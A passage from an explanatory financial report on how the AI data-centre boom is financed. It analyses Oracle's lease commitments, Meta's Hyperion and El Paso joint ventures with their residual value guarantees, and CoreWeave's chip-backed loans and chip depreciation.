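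Oracle's cash flow is also weaker than the headline figure. Its operating cash flow of $23.1 billion included $11.4 billion that customers had paid in advance, on terms that accountants treat as partly a loan. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about −$16.8 billion. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* gives capital spending as $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion net of customer prepayments. Using the lower figure without also removing the prepayments from operating cash flow would probably count much of that money twice.

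The prepayments reduce how much Oracle has to borrow. In June, Oracle said customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware. It had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the year to May 2026. It planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity over the following year, with no more debt in calendar 2026. It has since sold $20 billion of shares. If it keeps to the plan, it will seek roughly another $20 billion by the end of May 2027 and won't borrow any of it before January 2027.

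One more cut by S&P would lower its rating of Oracle's bonds to high-yield, and some investors are not allowed to hold high-yield bonds. The default swap quote also suggests concern. If lenders lose 60% in a default, as assumed earlier, a premium of 2.95% breaks even at about a 5% chance of default a year. Swap premiums tend to overstate the risk, so the true chance is almost certainly lower.

### A few very large customers

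Oracle's contracted future revenue of $664 billion is more than twice the rent it has promised to pay. But Oracle must also pay for chips, electricity and staff out of that revenue, much of which depends on a few companies. The Next Web reported that four customers each signed contracts for more than $8 billion in the quarter to May 2026.

OpenAI is probably the largest customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If the contract is still that size and OpenAI has used little of it, it makes up about 45% of the total. Whether OpenAI can pay depends on revenue it has yet to earn.

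Oracle's leases could also outlast the customer contracts they serve. Oracle expects about half of the $664 billion to become revenue within three years, according to 龙玥's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), a report on the company's September earnings call. If Oracle rents a building for fifteen years to serve a five-year contract, it has to find customers for the last ten years, when the first set of chips will be obsolete.

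Oracle's best answer is that it has had no trouble so far. On the call, Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, put chip utilisation at 97.9%. He said every chip contract that ended during the quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20% higher price, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. This is strong evidence that computing is scarce in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it will still be scarce in 2035.

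### Abilene and New Mexico

Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, is an example of the chain of leases and loans working. Crusoe, which builds data centres and rents out AI computing, develops the site with outside investors, and by the middle of 2025 JPMorgan Chase had agreed to lend more than $9 billion for it. By September 2026 Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings, or 75% of the capacity, according to 龙玥. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Lenders want to see this kind of occupancy and use before they refinance a construction loan.

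The campus in New Mexico is at an earlier and riskier stage. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that about twenty banks were lending about $18 billion to build it. Stack Infrastructure is a developer of the site. Oracle plans to generate electricity there with fuel cells. A gas pipeline meant to supply the site has since fallen behind schedule, according to a later Bloomberg report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and in September Oracle was still seeking an air permit.

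Analysts on the September call asked about delays there and at another site in Wisconsin, where Oracle was working with the local regulator on a grid connection. Magouyrk replied that construction at both was going well and that neither would affect Oracle's revenue or profit forecasts for the year to May 2027. He added that Oracle has sites across the country and abroad, and that large campuses open in phases.

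This reassures Oracle's shareholders more than the banks. If Oracle's forecast did not include a site, the site can open a year late without affecting the forecast, but the developer's interest bill grows during the delay. At an assumed rate of 6.5%, interest on a fully drawn $18 billion loan is almost $100 million a month.

### Who loses if something goes wrong

When a building is late, the developer loses first, because it owes interest but collects no rent. It uses up its reserves and then has to ask its investors for more money. Many leases also let the tenant claim compensation for a delay, or leave if the building is still unfinished after a final deadline. If the tenant leaves, the lenders are left with a claim on a half-built data centre, so they usually prefer to extend the loan.

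Oracle normally owes no rent until it can use the building, but a delay still hurts it because it can't supply computing to its customers, and chips it has already bought lose value in storage. Oracle expects about 13% of its contracted revenue, or $86 billion, in the twelve months after August 2026. To reach half of the total within three years, it needs an average of about $123 billion in each of the following two years. It can do that only if most of its buildings open roughly on time. A delay also leaves the AI company at the end of the chain with less computing, and that company may turn to one of Oracle's competitors.

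The losses fall in a different order if the building is finished but Oracle's customer can't pay. Oracle still owes the full rent, so the developer and its lenders lose nothing at first. Oracle has to cover the rent from its other businesses or rent the computers to someone else, which at today's prices might even leave it better off. But a large AI company is most likely to run out of money when investors have turned against the whole industry, and other buyers of computing would then be cutting back too.

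The trouble would reach the lenders through Oracle's credit rating. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, long-term investors would want a higher interest rate on any debt backed by its rent. Developers with an Oracle lease would then find it harder to refinance, even if their buildings were full and Oracle paid its rent on time.

An Oracle bankruptcy is unlikely, but it would leave landlords able to claim much less than the full rent due under their leases. A bankrupt tenant in the United States can reject a lease, and the law caps the landlord's claim for lost future rent at three years' worth or less. The construction lenders would then depend on a new tenant being found for the building.

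### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet on the day it can start using the building. It records the rent it still has to pay as a liability, and the right to use the building as an asset. Before that day, the lease appears only in a footnote.

The tenant records the present value of the rents, which is the amount that would cover all the payments if invested today at a given interest rate. For example, rent of $100 million a year for fifteen years adds up to $1.5 billion, but at 5% its present value on the day the lease starts is about $1.04 billion. If the building is still two years from opening, the present value today is about $940 million.

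The lease commitments in a company's footnotes can be far larger than the lease liabilities on its balance sheet. On 30 November 2025, Oracle's balance sheet showed $16.3 billion of long-term operating lease liabilities, while its leases that had not yet started came to $248 billion. The first figure is a present value and leaves out some kinds of lease, but those differences explain only part of the gap. If all $288 billion of the lease payments Oracle had promised by August 2026 started at once, on fifteen-year terms and discounted at 5%, they would add about $200 billion of liabilities, more than Oracle has borrowed in total.

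A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Lichtenberg explains as more than 70% certain. It records a residual value guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. If a company thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing, that is too low for the renewal rent to count, and the 40% chance of leaving is too low for the guarantee to count. The company therefore records neither, even though it will either renew or leave and may face a large bill in both cases.

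### The case for the rule and the case against it

David Gonzales, one of the Moody's accounting analysts who studied these leases, told Fortune that the companies have not "avoided a liability through structuring". They have not yet received what they will be paying for, and will record the liability when they do. Companies treat other long-term orders in much the same way. An airline that orders planes for 2030, for example, doesn't record the whole price as debt today.

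The rule is also fairer than it may look, because Oracle leaves its $664 billion of future revenue off the balance sheet too. Adding only the future rent would show the cost of its contracts without the income.

The companies have said little in defence of the practice. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft declined to comment on the Moody's study, and Alphabet and Oracle didn't respond to Fortune's request. When Oracle talks about its finances, it stresses prepayments and future cash. Hilary Maxson, its chief financial officer, told analysts in September that each project would turn almost all of its after-tax operating earnings into free cash flow once it was running at scale.

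The best argument against the rule is that a bank may lend $2 billion on the basis of a lease years before the tenant records anything. An investor who looks only at the tenant's balance sheet will not see that the tenant's promise supports the debt. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes from its November report, the Federal Reserve similarly wrote that companies with strong credit can support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets".

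Rating agencies calculate their own version of a company's debt, and Moody's is considering adding an amount for the cash it expects these leases and guarantees to cost. This wouldn't require new accounting rules, so a company's rating could come under pressure before the leases appear in its accounts. That would matter most for a borrower as close to the bottom of investment grade as Oracle.

### What Moody's counted

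Moody's calculated in February 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments as of the end of 2025. Leases that had not yet started accounted for $662 billion of this, equal to 113% of the companies' debt as adjusted by Moody's.

That percentage implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. It compares many years of undiscounted rent with debt at roughly its present value, so it overstates the size of the leases relative to the debt. If the $662 billion falls due evenly over fifteen years and the first payment is three years away, its present value at a 5% discount rate is about $415 billion, or 71% of the debt. This is still a very large commitment for companies that investors think of as having little debt.

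Oracle's $248 billion was more than a third of the total, although Oracle had the weakest credit of the five companies. The richer companies' lease commitments were growing quickly too. Alphabet reported $42.6 billion of uncommenced leases in the third quarter of 2025, up from $23.9 billion one quarter earlier.

### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Fed's count covers the same five companies plus the AI chip designers Broadcom and Nvidia. By mid-2026 the seven had more than $1 trillion of uncommenced leases and more than $2 trillion of other commitments. These other commitments were residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The total includes energy contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

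Michael Barr of the Fed's Board called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". "Nominal" means the Fed did not discount later payments. For example, a company that issues a twenty-year, $1 billion bond at 5% reports a debt of $1 billion, although it will pay $2 billion in interest and principal. The Fed's total would count a lease with the same payments as $2 billion.

Counting the maximum amount makes the most difference for guarantees. If a company guarantees up to $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of paying $300 million, its expected cost is $30 million, but the Fed's method counts the full $1 billion. A take-or-pay contract costs the full amount, but the buyer gets chips or electricity that it can often use or resell. With a bond, the borrower has already received the cash and usually spent it.

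Adding the leases to the rest of the data-centre debt would also count some money twice, because Oracle's rent pays off the developer's construction loan. The Bank of England's $4 trillion figure combines debt and commitments, but only as an upper limit on what hyperscalers could have to pay.

The $3 trillion could still cause harm. The expected cost of a guarantee is a fair guide to the risk when guarantees are independent, as with fire insurance on houses in different towns, but guarantees on data centres and chips all depend on demand for AI computing. If that demand fell sharply, many of them would come due in the same few months, while the companies were still paying rent on buildings they no longer needed.

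## Meta's Hyperion data centre and its separate borrowing company

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta owned the site and had begun construction before it brought in outside money, whereas Oracle rents buildings that developers own from the start. In October 2025 Meta gave up 80% of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, and agreed to rent the campus back once it is finished. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion to pay for Blue Owl's share. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) described the arrangement as the largest private capital deal on record.

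### Where the $30 billion came from

Meta plans about 2 gigawatts of capacity at first, ten times the 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate. At his prices, the buildings and power connections for a 2-gigawatt campus would cost $26 billion, close to the roughly $27 billion that Meta (2025) announced. Neither figure includes the computers, which would cost another $56 billion at his prices.

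Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total investment at about $30 billion and writes that Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for its 80% stake. Meta announced that Blue Owl's funds had put about $7 billion of cash into the joint venture, and that Meta had taken about $3 billion out. These figures are compatible because the $2.5 billion is equity, which Morgan Stanley raised alongside the debt, and the $7 billion is Blue Owl's first payment into the venture. At least $4.5 billion of that payment must have come from borrowing.

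Since $7 billion bought 80% of the venture, Meta's 20% was worth about $1.75 billion. Meta's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists the stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, close to this estimate. Meta had also withdrawn $3 billion, so the land and unfinished buildings it contributed were worth about $4.75 billion, and it had in effect got back more than half of that.

Van Nieuwerburgh describes Beignet as the joint venture itself. Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised the main bond buyers, gives a slightly different account, in which Blue Owl's funds sold the debt and invested the proceeds in the venture. Beignet therefore appears to hold Blue Owl's 80% share, and its bondholders depend on the rent that reaches that share. Beignet is "bankruptcy-remote", meaning its lawyers have limited what it can do and separated its assets from Blue Owl's, so Blue Owl's creditors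 should not be able to seize the campus if Blue Owl failed.

Blue Owl's share of the $27 billion building cost is $21.6 billion, but the financing raised almost $30 billion. Most of the difference is probably for interest. At 6.58%, Beignet owes about $1.8 billion in interest a year, or roughly $6.5 billion between October 2025 and June 2029, when the first rent is due.

Van Nieuwerburgh divides $27 billion of debt by $30 billion of assets to get leverage of 90%. Meta's own leverage at the end of 2025 was 25% using the book value of its equity and 4% using the market value. With 90% leverage, a 10% fall in the value of the campus would wipe out the owners' equity. S&P Global nevertheless rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, because Meta's promises protect the bondholders far more than the owners' small stake does.

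### Four years at a time

Meta's leases start in 2029 and last four years. Meta can renew them four times, for a total of up to 20 years. The last lease would end in 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal, Meta can leave the whole campus or only some of the buildings.

The rent for the first four years totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Beignet repays $27.3 billion at 6.58% in equal instalments over 20 years, it needs about $2.5 billion a year. Blue Owl's 80% share of the rent is also about $2.5 billion a year. The partners seem to have set the rent mainly to repay the bonds, which would leave Blue Owl's investors little income until the debt is gone.

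On the same assumptions, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion after the first four years. If Meta left then and owed nothing more, Beignet would have to find another tenant for a huge campus in rural Louisiana, and hardly any lender would treat that as an A+ risk.

### How the guarantee works

Meta therefore also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, it has promised to pay the difference. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the bond debt, and falls over time.

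This invented example ignores how the partners would divide the money. Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, when the guaranteed value has fallen to $24 billion, and the campus sells for $15 billion. Meta would owe the $9 billion difference. It would owe $19 billion if the best offer were $5 billion, and nothing if a buyer paid $26 billion.

The guarantee covers only the first 16 years. If Meta renews for the last four years, its rent should pay off the remaining debt, about $8.5 billion on the earlier assumptions. If Meta leaves at the end of year 16, the guarantee still applies.

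This makes Meta's right to leave less valuable than it looks. In the example, Meta can leave for free if other companies want the campus. If nobody does, leaving costs $19 billion, while staying another four years costs about $12 billion at the same rent. Meta might then keep paying for a campus it barely uses. The right to leave helps most if Meta needs less computing while other companies still want more. If demand falls across the industry, Meta loses about as much as it would have as the owner.

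### Why Meta accepted a higher interest rate

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, and that this adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt. Meta pays the extra interest through higher rent.

The estimate is fairly reasonable. One percentage point on $27.3 billion is $273 million a year. If Beignet repaid nothing until 2049, the extra interest would come to about $6.4 billion. If it repays in equal instalments from 2029, the total is about $4.9 billion. Most of this interest is due many years from now, so at a 5% discount rate it was worth roughly $3 billion to $4 billion in 2025.

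Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the cost mainly to protect its share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and they might pay less for its shares if it looked more like an owner of expensive infrastructure. Meta's shares were worth well over $1 trillion, so a fall of half a percent would have cost shareholders more than $5 billion. That makes the motive plausible, but Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't estimate how much the structure raised the share price. The argument also works only if investors care whether a commitment is on the balance sheet or in a footnote they can all read.

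Protecting Meta's credit rating is a weaker explanation. If Meta had borrowed the $27.3 billion itself, its bonds would have risen from about 21% to 28% of its combined bonds and book equity, which is still low for such a profitable company. S&P also studied the guarantee closely enough to rate Beignet, so the structure did not hide the commitment from the agency.

Meta has also borrowed in its own name. It sold $30 billion of bonds in the same month as the Hyperion deal, according to Fi-Desk's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*, and another $25 billion in April 2026. By the end of June it had $83.7 billion of debt, and its free cash flow for the quarter was only $784 million, according to its finance chief, Susan Li, in an analyst call transcript published by Meta (2026). In November it raised $15 billion in dollars, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part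 US bond sale to fund AI* (2026), and €9 billion in its first euro bond sale. Unless it has repaid a lot since June, it now owes well over $100 billion.

Li said Meta uses the partnerships for flexibility, because they let it reconsider its computing needs every four years. She also said Meta wants long-term capital for long-lived projects, and cited a later deal with BlackRock as an example of a new source. By 2026, the need for more sources of money is probably the best explanation. It is less convincing for October 2025, when investors placed about $125 billion of orders for Meta's $30 billion of bonds. Meta could easily have borrowed more in its own name then, so Van Nieuwerburgh's argument about the share price explains the original deal better.

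### Who bought the bonds

Funds managed by PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought most of the bonds. Longport, a brokerage's news service, relayed reports that PIMCO bought $18 billion. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). If both figures are right, the two firms bought more than three quarters of the debt for their clients. Beignet sold the bonds under Rule 144A, so the buyers can resell them.

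Meta's next deal, in July 2026, is the best guide to how investors' view of such bonds changed. Investors wanted yields above 7% on very similar debt, according to *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026), an article in the data-centre trade magazine Capacity. If they had also wanted 7% on Beignet's bonds, those bonds would have been worth about 96 cents on the dollar, a modest paper loss for an investor who plans to hold them until 2049.

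Hyperion has grown since the financing. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* that Meta's planned investment there had risen from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in under two years. At the end of March, Meta still put the cost of the joint venture's part at about $27 billion, so the larger figure probably includes later phases or equipment outside the venture. Construction will continue through 2030, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the campus could eventually exceed 5 gigawatts, according to Bisnow, a property news site.

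### The copy in El Paso

Meta (2026) announced the July deal as a joint venture with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The borrowing vehicle is called Sopaipilla.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Planned capacity | About 2 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl's funds | BlackRock's funds |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
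| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Bonds mature | 2049 | 2048 |
| Guaranteed value at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Spread over government bonds | 2.25 percentage points | About 2.9 points when marketing began |

The El Paso leases have the same terms as Hyperion's, with a first term of four years and four options to renew. The debt is 89% of the building cost, compared with 101% for Hyperion, partly because El Paso should start earning rent sooner. The banks began marketing the bonds at a spread of about 2.875 percentage points, according to *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (Gambale and Barbuscia, 2026). That is roughly 0.6 points more than Hyperion's spread and would add about $78 million a year in interest on the full amount.

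Capacity attributes this to investors charging for the project's own risks and relying less on Meta's name. But Meta's own borrowing had become more expensive too. In April it paid higher spreads on nearly every part of its $25 billion bond sale than it had in October, and peak orders fell to $96 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Gambale and Barbuscia attribute July's weaker demand mainly to the number of very large technology bonds on sale, along with doubts about AI spending and a rise in oil prices. The amount of new debt probably explains much of the higher cost.

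Demand for Meta's own bonds was strong again by November. Its €9 billion sale, at interest rates from 4.3% to 6.4%, drew a record €53 billion of orders, according to *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026).

Weaker companies can also borrow against Meta's promises, but on worse terms. CleanSpark, a lower-rated developer building a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In November, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was preparing a loan secured by both chips and a contract with Meta.

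### Is it hidden debt?

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short article in the Bank for International Settlements' quarterly review, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". It argues that promises like Meta's work much like debt but mostly stay off the company's balance sheet.

Meta has a strong defence against the claim that this borrowing is hidden. Its quarterly report describes the leases, the guarantee and the partners' shares. It also gives Meta's maximum loss from the venture, which was $45.99 billion at the end of March. That total includes the $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee, Meta's $2.37 billion stake and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion that Meta still has to invest. Meta could lose the full amount only if it paid the rent, left and then found the campus worthless. Still, an analyst who reads the report can easily add the commitment to Meta's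 debt.

Under US rules, a company must put a vehicle like this on its own balance sheet if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and has a large enough stake in those results. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property, but it concluded that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it doesn't control those. Yet those decisions matter mainly if Meta leaves. Meta also judges that a payment under the guarantee is not probable, so it records no liability for one. Both judgements can be correct, since an unlikely event can still have the largest effect on the venture's value, but together they keep almost all of the arrangement off Meta's balance sheet.

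EY, Meta's auditor, listed the accounting treatment as a key audit matter in the annual report, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use this label for judgements that are especially difficult to check. The news service called it a warning, but the label doesn't mean that EY thought Meta was wrong.

Van Nieuwerburgh is right that the balance sheet understates what Meta has promised. Even when the leases start in 2029, Meta may record only the first four years of rent, worth about $11 billion at a 5% discount rate, which is well under half of the debt its promises support. But he goes slightly too far when he writes that either the future rent or the guarantee is certain to become a liability. Meta would owe neither if it left and the campus were still worth more than the guaranteed amount.

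The claim that the partners share the risk is less well supported than the claim that Meta discloses it. Meta's guarantee leaves it with most of the risk that the campus will lose value, at least for the first 16 years, although Capacity writes that the outside partner carries that risk. Blue Owl's investors can lose their $2.5 billion, and they gain if the campus is worth much more than it cost to build. The bondholders mostly take the risk that Meta won't pay. "Shadow borrowing" is a fair name for this arrangement, though Meta did not keep the terms secret.

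### When the risk returns to Meta

Meta still bears some of the risk, according to findvalue23 in the investment newsletter *Study*, which draws on S&P's analysis. Meta must pay full rent even if construction is late, in exchange for credits it receives gradually, and must cover any costs above 105% of the budget. Landlords normally bear much of this risk, as Oracle's do.

| What happens | What Meta pays | Who else could lose |
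|---|---|---|
| Construction is late | Full rent, with credits later | Nobody at first |
| Costs exceed the budget by more than 5% | Everything above 105% | The owners, for the first 5% |
| Meta leaves and the campus has kept its value | Nothing more | Nobody |
| Meta leaves and the campus has lost value | The shortfall below the guaranteed value | Blue Owl's investors |
| Meta leaves but the guarantee's conditions are not met | Possibly nothing | Blue Owl's investors, then bondholders |
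| Meta goes bankrupt | Whatever the court allows | Blue Owl's investors, then bondholders |

The first renewal date is in 2033, so a fall in AI demand in 2027 would not immediately trigger the guarantee. Meta would have several years to find another use for the campus or another company to share it.

Meta could probably afford the payment, too. Its operations brought in $32.2 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $28 billion guarantee. Advertising provided about 98% of its revenue, so it could still pay if AI products failed to make money. It spends most of this cash on new data centres, but in a slump it would presumably build fewer.

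The risk grows as Meta repeats the structure. The guarantees for Hyperion and El Paso together start at about $41 billion, and both depend on what data centres are worth in the early 2030s. At the end of March, before the El Paso deal, Meta had signed another $183 billion of leases that had not yet started. If Meta needed much less computing, it could face shortfalls on several campuses while still paying rent on many others.

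Meta might even pay when the contract doesn't require it to. If the guarantee failed because of an unmet condition and bondholders lost money, investors would demand much higher interest on the next deal, or refuse to lend. Citigroup faced a similar choice in 2007 and rescued investment vehicles it had no contractual duty to support, taking their assets onto its own balance sheet.

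## Loans secured on chips: CoreWeave and Nvidia

A neocloud is a newer, smaller company that rents out AI chips, which it often buys with borrowed money. CoreWeave, one of the largest, mined cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. Unlike Meta, it has no advertising income to repay its lenders if demand for AI is weaker than expected, so it gives them a claim on its chips and its customers' contracts. It buys the chips from Nvidia, which owns some of CoreWeave's shares.

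### How a neocloud borrows

CoreWeave first signs a multi-year computing contract with a customer. Most such contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer owes the money even if it doesn't use the chips. CoreWeave moves the contract into a subsidiary, which takes out a delayed draw term loan and draws the money in stages as chips arrive.

The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. Interest and repayments come out of that account before the parent company, CoreWeave, gets anything, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analyst newsletter's study of seven of these loans. The loan CoreWeave arranged in August 2026 covers 70% of the equipment's cost. For $100 million of chips, the lenders would provide $70 million and CoreWeave would have to provide the other $30 million.

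CoreWeave guarantees nearly all of these loans, so borrowing through a separate subsidiary gives it little protection. If a customer stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips and also demand money from CoreWeave. Under one loan from 2025, if the customer negotiates a lower price, the repayments stay the same unless the lenders agree to reduce them, so CoreWeave may have to make up the difference.

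### From 15% interest to an investment-grade rating

CoreWeave announced its first large chip-backed loan in the summer of 2023, borrowing $2.3 billion from a group led by Blackstone and Magnetar Capital. Lenders had little experience of AI chips as security, so they charged a high interest rate. The effective rate, including fees, is 15%, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave still owed $1.1 billion of this loan at the end of September 2026.

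CoreWeave's 2026 loans are cheaper. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives the terms of three of them, and *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the terms of a fourth, which CoreWeave was still completing in early December. The loans' interest rates are a fixed margin above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars.

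| Loan | Maximum size | Margin over SOFR | Rating | Customers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | A3 / A (low) | Meta |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | Two large companies with high-yield ratings |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | A mix of AI, finance and technology companies |
| December 2026 | $4.3 billion | 3.00 points | A- expected | Meta |

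All four loans finance similar equipment, so their prices differ mostly because of the customers. Both loans backed by Meta's contracts have or are expected to get investment-grade ratings, although CoreWeave is a high-yield borrower. CoreWeave did not have to guarantee the March loan, apart from some standard exceptions.

The August loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, as CoreWeave's law firm confirms in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Contracts behind the earlier loans ran until the debt was due. For the August loan's last two years, the lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing the contracts or finding new customers for used chips.

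Global Data Center Hub argues that the extra percentage point over the May loan is the market's first price for that risk. This is a reasonable reading, because the August loan had the same ratings, was slightly shorter and had more varied customers behind it. But the margin on loans against Meta's contracts also rose by 0.75 percentage points between March and December, which suggests that lenders were charging more for this kind of debt in general. That probably explains some of the August increase.

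Investors still want these loans. In late November, banks were offering the newest one at a margin of 3.25 points, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). They were able to cut the margin after orders passed $8 billion (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026), nearly twice the size of the six-year loan. Because this happened during a sell-off in AI shares, it is good evidence of demand for debt that Meta will in effect repay, but weaker evidence about CoreWeave's other debt.

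### What CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave's debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company had owed roughly $21 billion at the end of 2025, so it probably owed close to $47 billion at the end of September. The seven chip-backed loans accounted for $17.6 billion of this. Most of the rest was bonds, convertible notes (bonds that investors can exchange for shares) and credit from suppliers.

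In the third quarter CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion, paid $846 million in net interest and lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest was about 23% of revenue. CoreWeave expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue.

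Two customers provided 30% and 24% of that quarter's revenue, as Sean (2026) notes in *Customer Concentration, Explained*. CoreWeave doesn't name them in its quarterly report. A year earlier, a single customer provided 67%. Losing the largest customer would still reduce CoreWeave's revenue by about $1.1 billion a quarter, more than its interest bill.

About 98% of CoreWeave's revenue comes from customers who have signed contracts reserving capacity, and it has $132.5 billion of contracted business still to deliver. These contracts are the best argument for lending to CoreWeave. They protect it from a temporary fall in rental prices, but only if the customers can and do pay.

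At the end of September, CoreWeave was due to repay $11.0 billion of principal in 2027, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion of this (43% to 62%) lies outside the chip-backed loans, so the parent company has to find that money itself.

Until the autumn, CoreWeave could borrow without offering security, and unsecured borrowing raised $14.5 billion of the year's new debt. On 10 November its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company would not use that market "at current yields", and its finance chief said this would hold through 2027. CoreWeave says it doesn't need unsecured debt. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business".

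The company's plan relies heavily on customers paying in advance. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after the call. A prepayment works much like a loan, except that CoreWeave owes computing instead of cash. In the third quarter it received $2.1 billion this way, more than its entire operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Without the advances, its operations would have used more cash than they generated.

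### Why chips are unusual collateral

Banks have lent against aircraft for decades. If an airline fails, the lender can take the plane and lease it to another airline, often for many more years. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that chips have a shorter economic life and are much more likely to become obsolete, so lenders can be less sure what the chips will be worth later.

A chip usually still works when it becomes obsolete. Its owner may replace it because a new one does more computing with the same electricity. In a data centre with no spare power, every old chip uses electricity that could run a more profitable one. Old chips can keep earning money for years if power and space are plentiful but chips are scarce.

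Chips are also worth more running than in storage. To run 20,000 seized chips, a lender would need staff and a building with power, cooling and fast connections between the machines. This is probably why the security for CoreWeave's December loan includes the agreement for its site in Dalton, Georgia, along with the chips and Meta's contract.

A neocloud is also most likely to default when computing prices are low and customers are leaving, which is a bad time for lenders to sell its chips. Other neoclouds would be in trouble too, and several lenders could be trying to sell the same model of chip in the same few months. Used-chip prices from a good year are a poor guide to what lenders would get in such a sale.

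### How long chips hold their value

Owners and lenders make different assumptions about how long AI chips last. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years in its accounts, having used five until 2023. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing faster. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years.

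The equipment's assumed lifespan makes a large difference to reported profits. Depreciation on $10 billion of equipment is about $1.7 billion a year if the company assumes it will last six years, and about $3.3 billion if it assumes three. The company has already spent the cash in either case, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits without helping it repay its loans.

Lenders want their money back sooner than the accounts would suggest. CoreWeave repays its May and August loans over about four and a half years. Cape Fear Advisors found similar terms in a lease that SpaceX signed for up to $51.3 billion of AI chips. Despite its investment-grade rating, SpaceX must pay 15% of the cost upfront and repay the rest within 4.75 years. Lenders seem willing to assume that the chips will be useful for about five years, but not six.

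Rental prices support the lenders' view better than Burry's, though they have both risen and fallen. An hour on Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023, cost several dollars when the chip was scarce and a little over $2 at many specialist providers by late 2025. Prices on long contracts held up better. In November 2025 Intrator told CNBC that CoreWeave had re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price after a contract ended, and that its A100s, launched in 2020, were fully booked.

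The 20% price rises that Oracle reported on expiring contracts are even stronger evidence, because most of the chips involved were at least four years old. Both companies were trying to reassure investors, and both were describing a shortage, but Oracle could hardly have raised the rent on those chips if they had become worthless after three years.

Resale prices would measure the collateral's value more directly than rental income, but they are harder to observe because most large owners rent out their chips and rarely sell thousands at once. Rental income is a reasonable substitute while the market is tight, but lenders relying on it would overestimate the collateral's value if many owners had to sell at the same time.

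### When a loan exceeds its collateral

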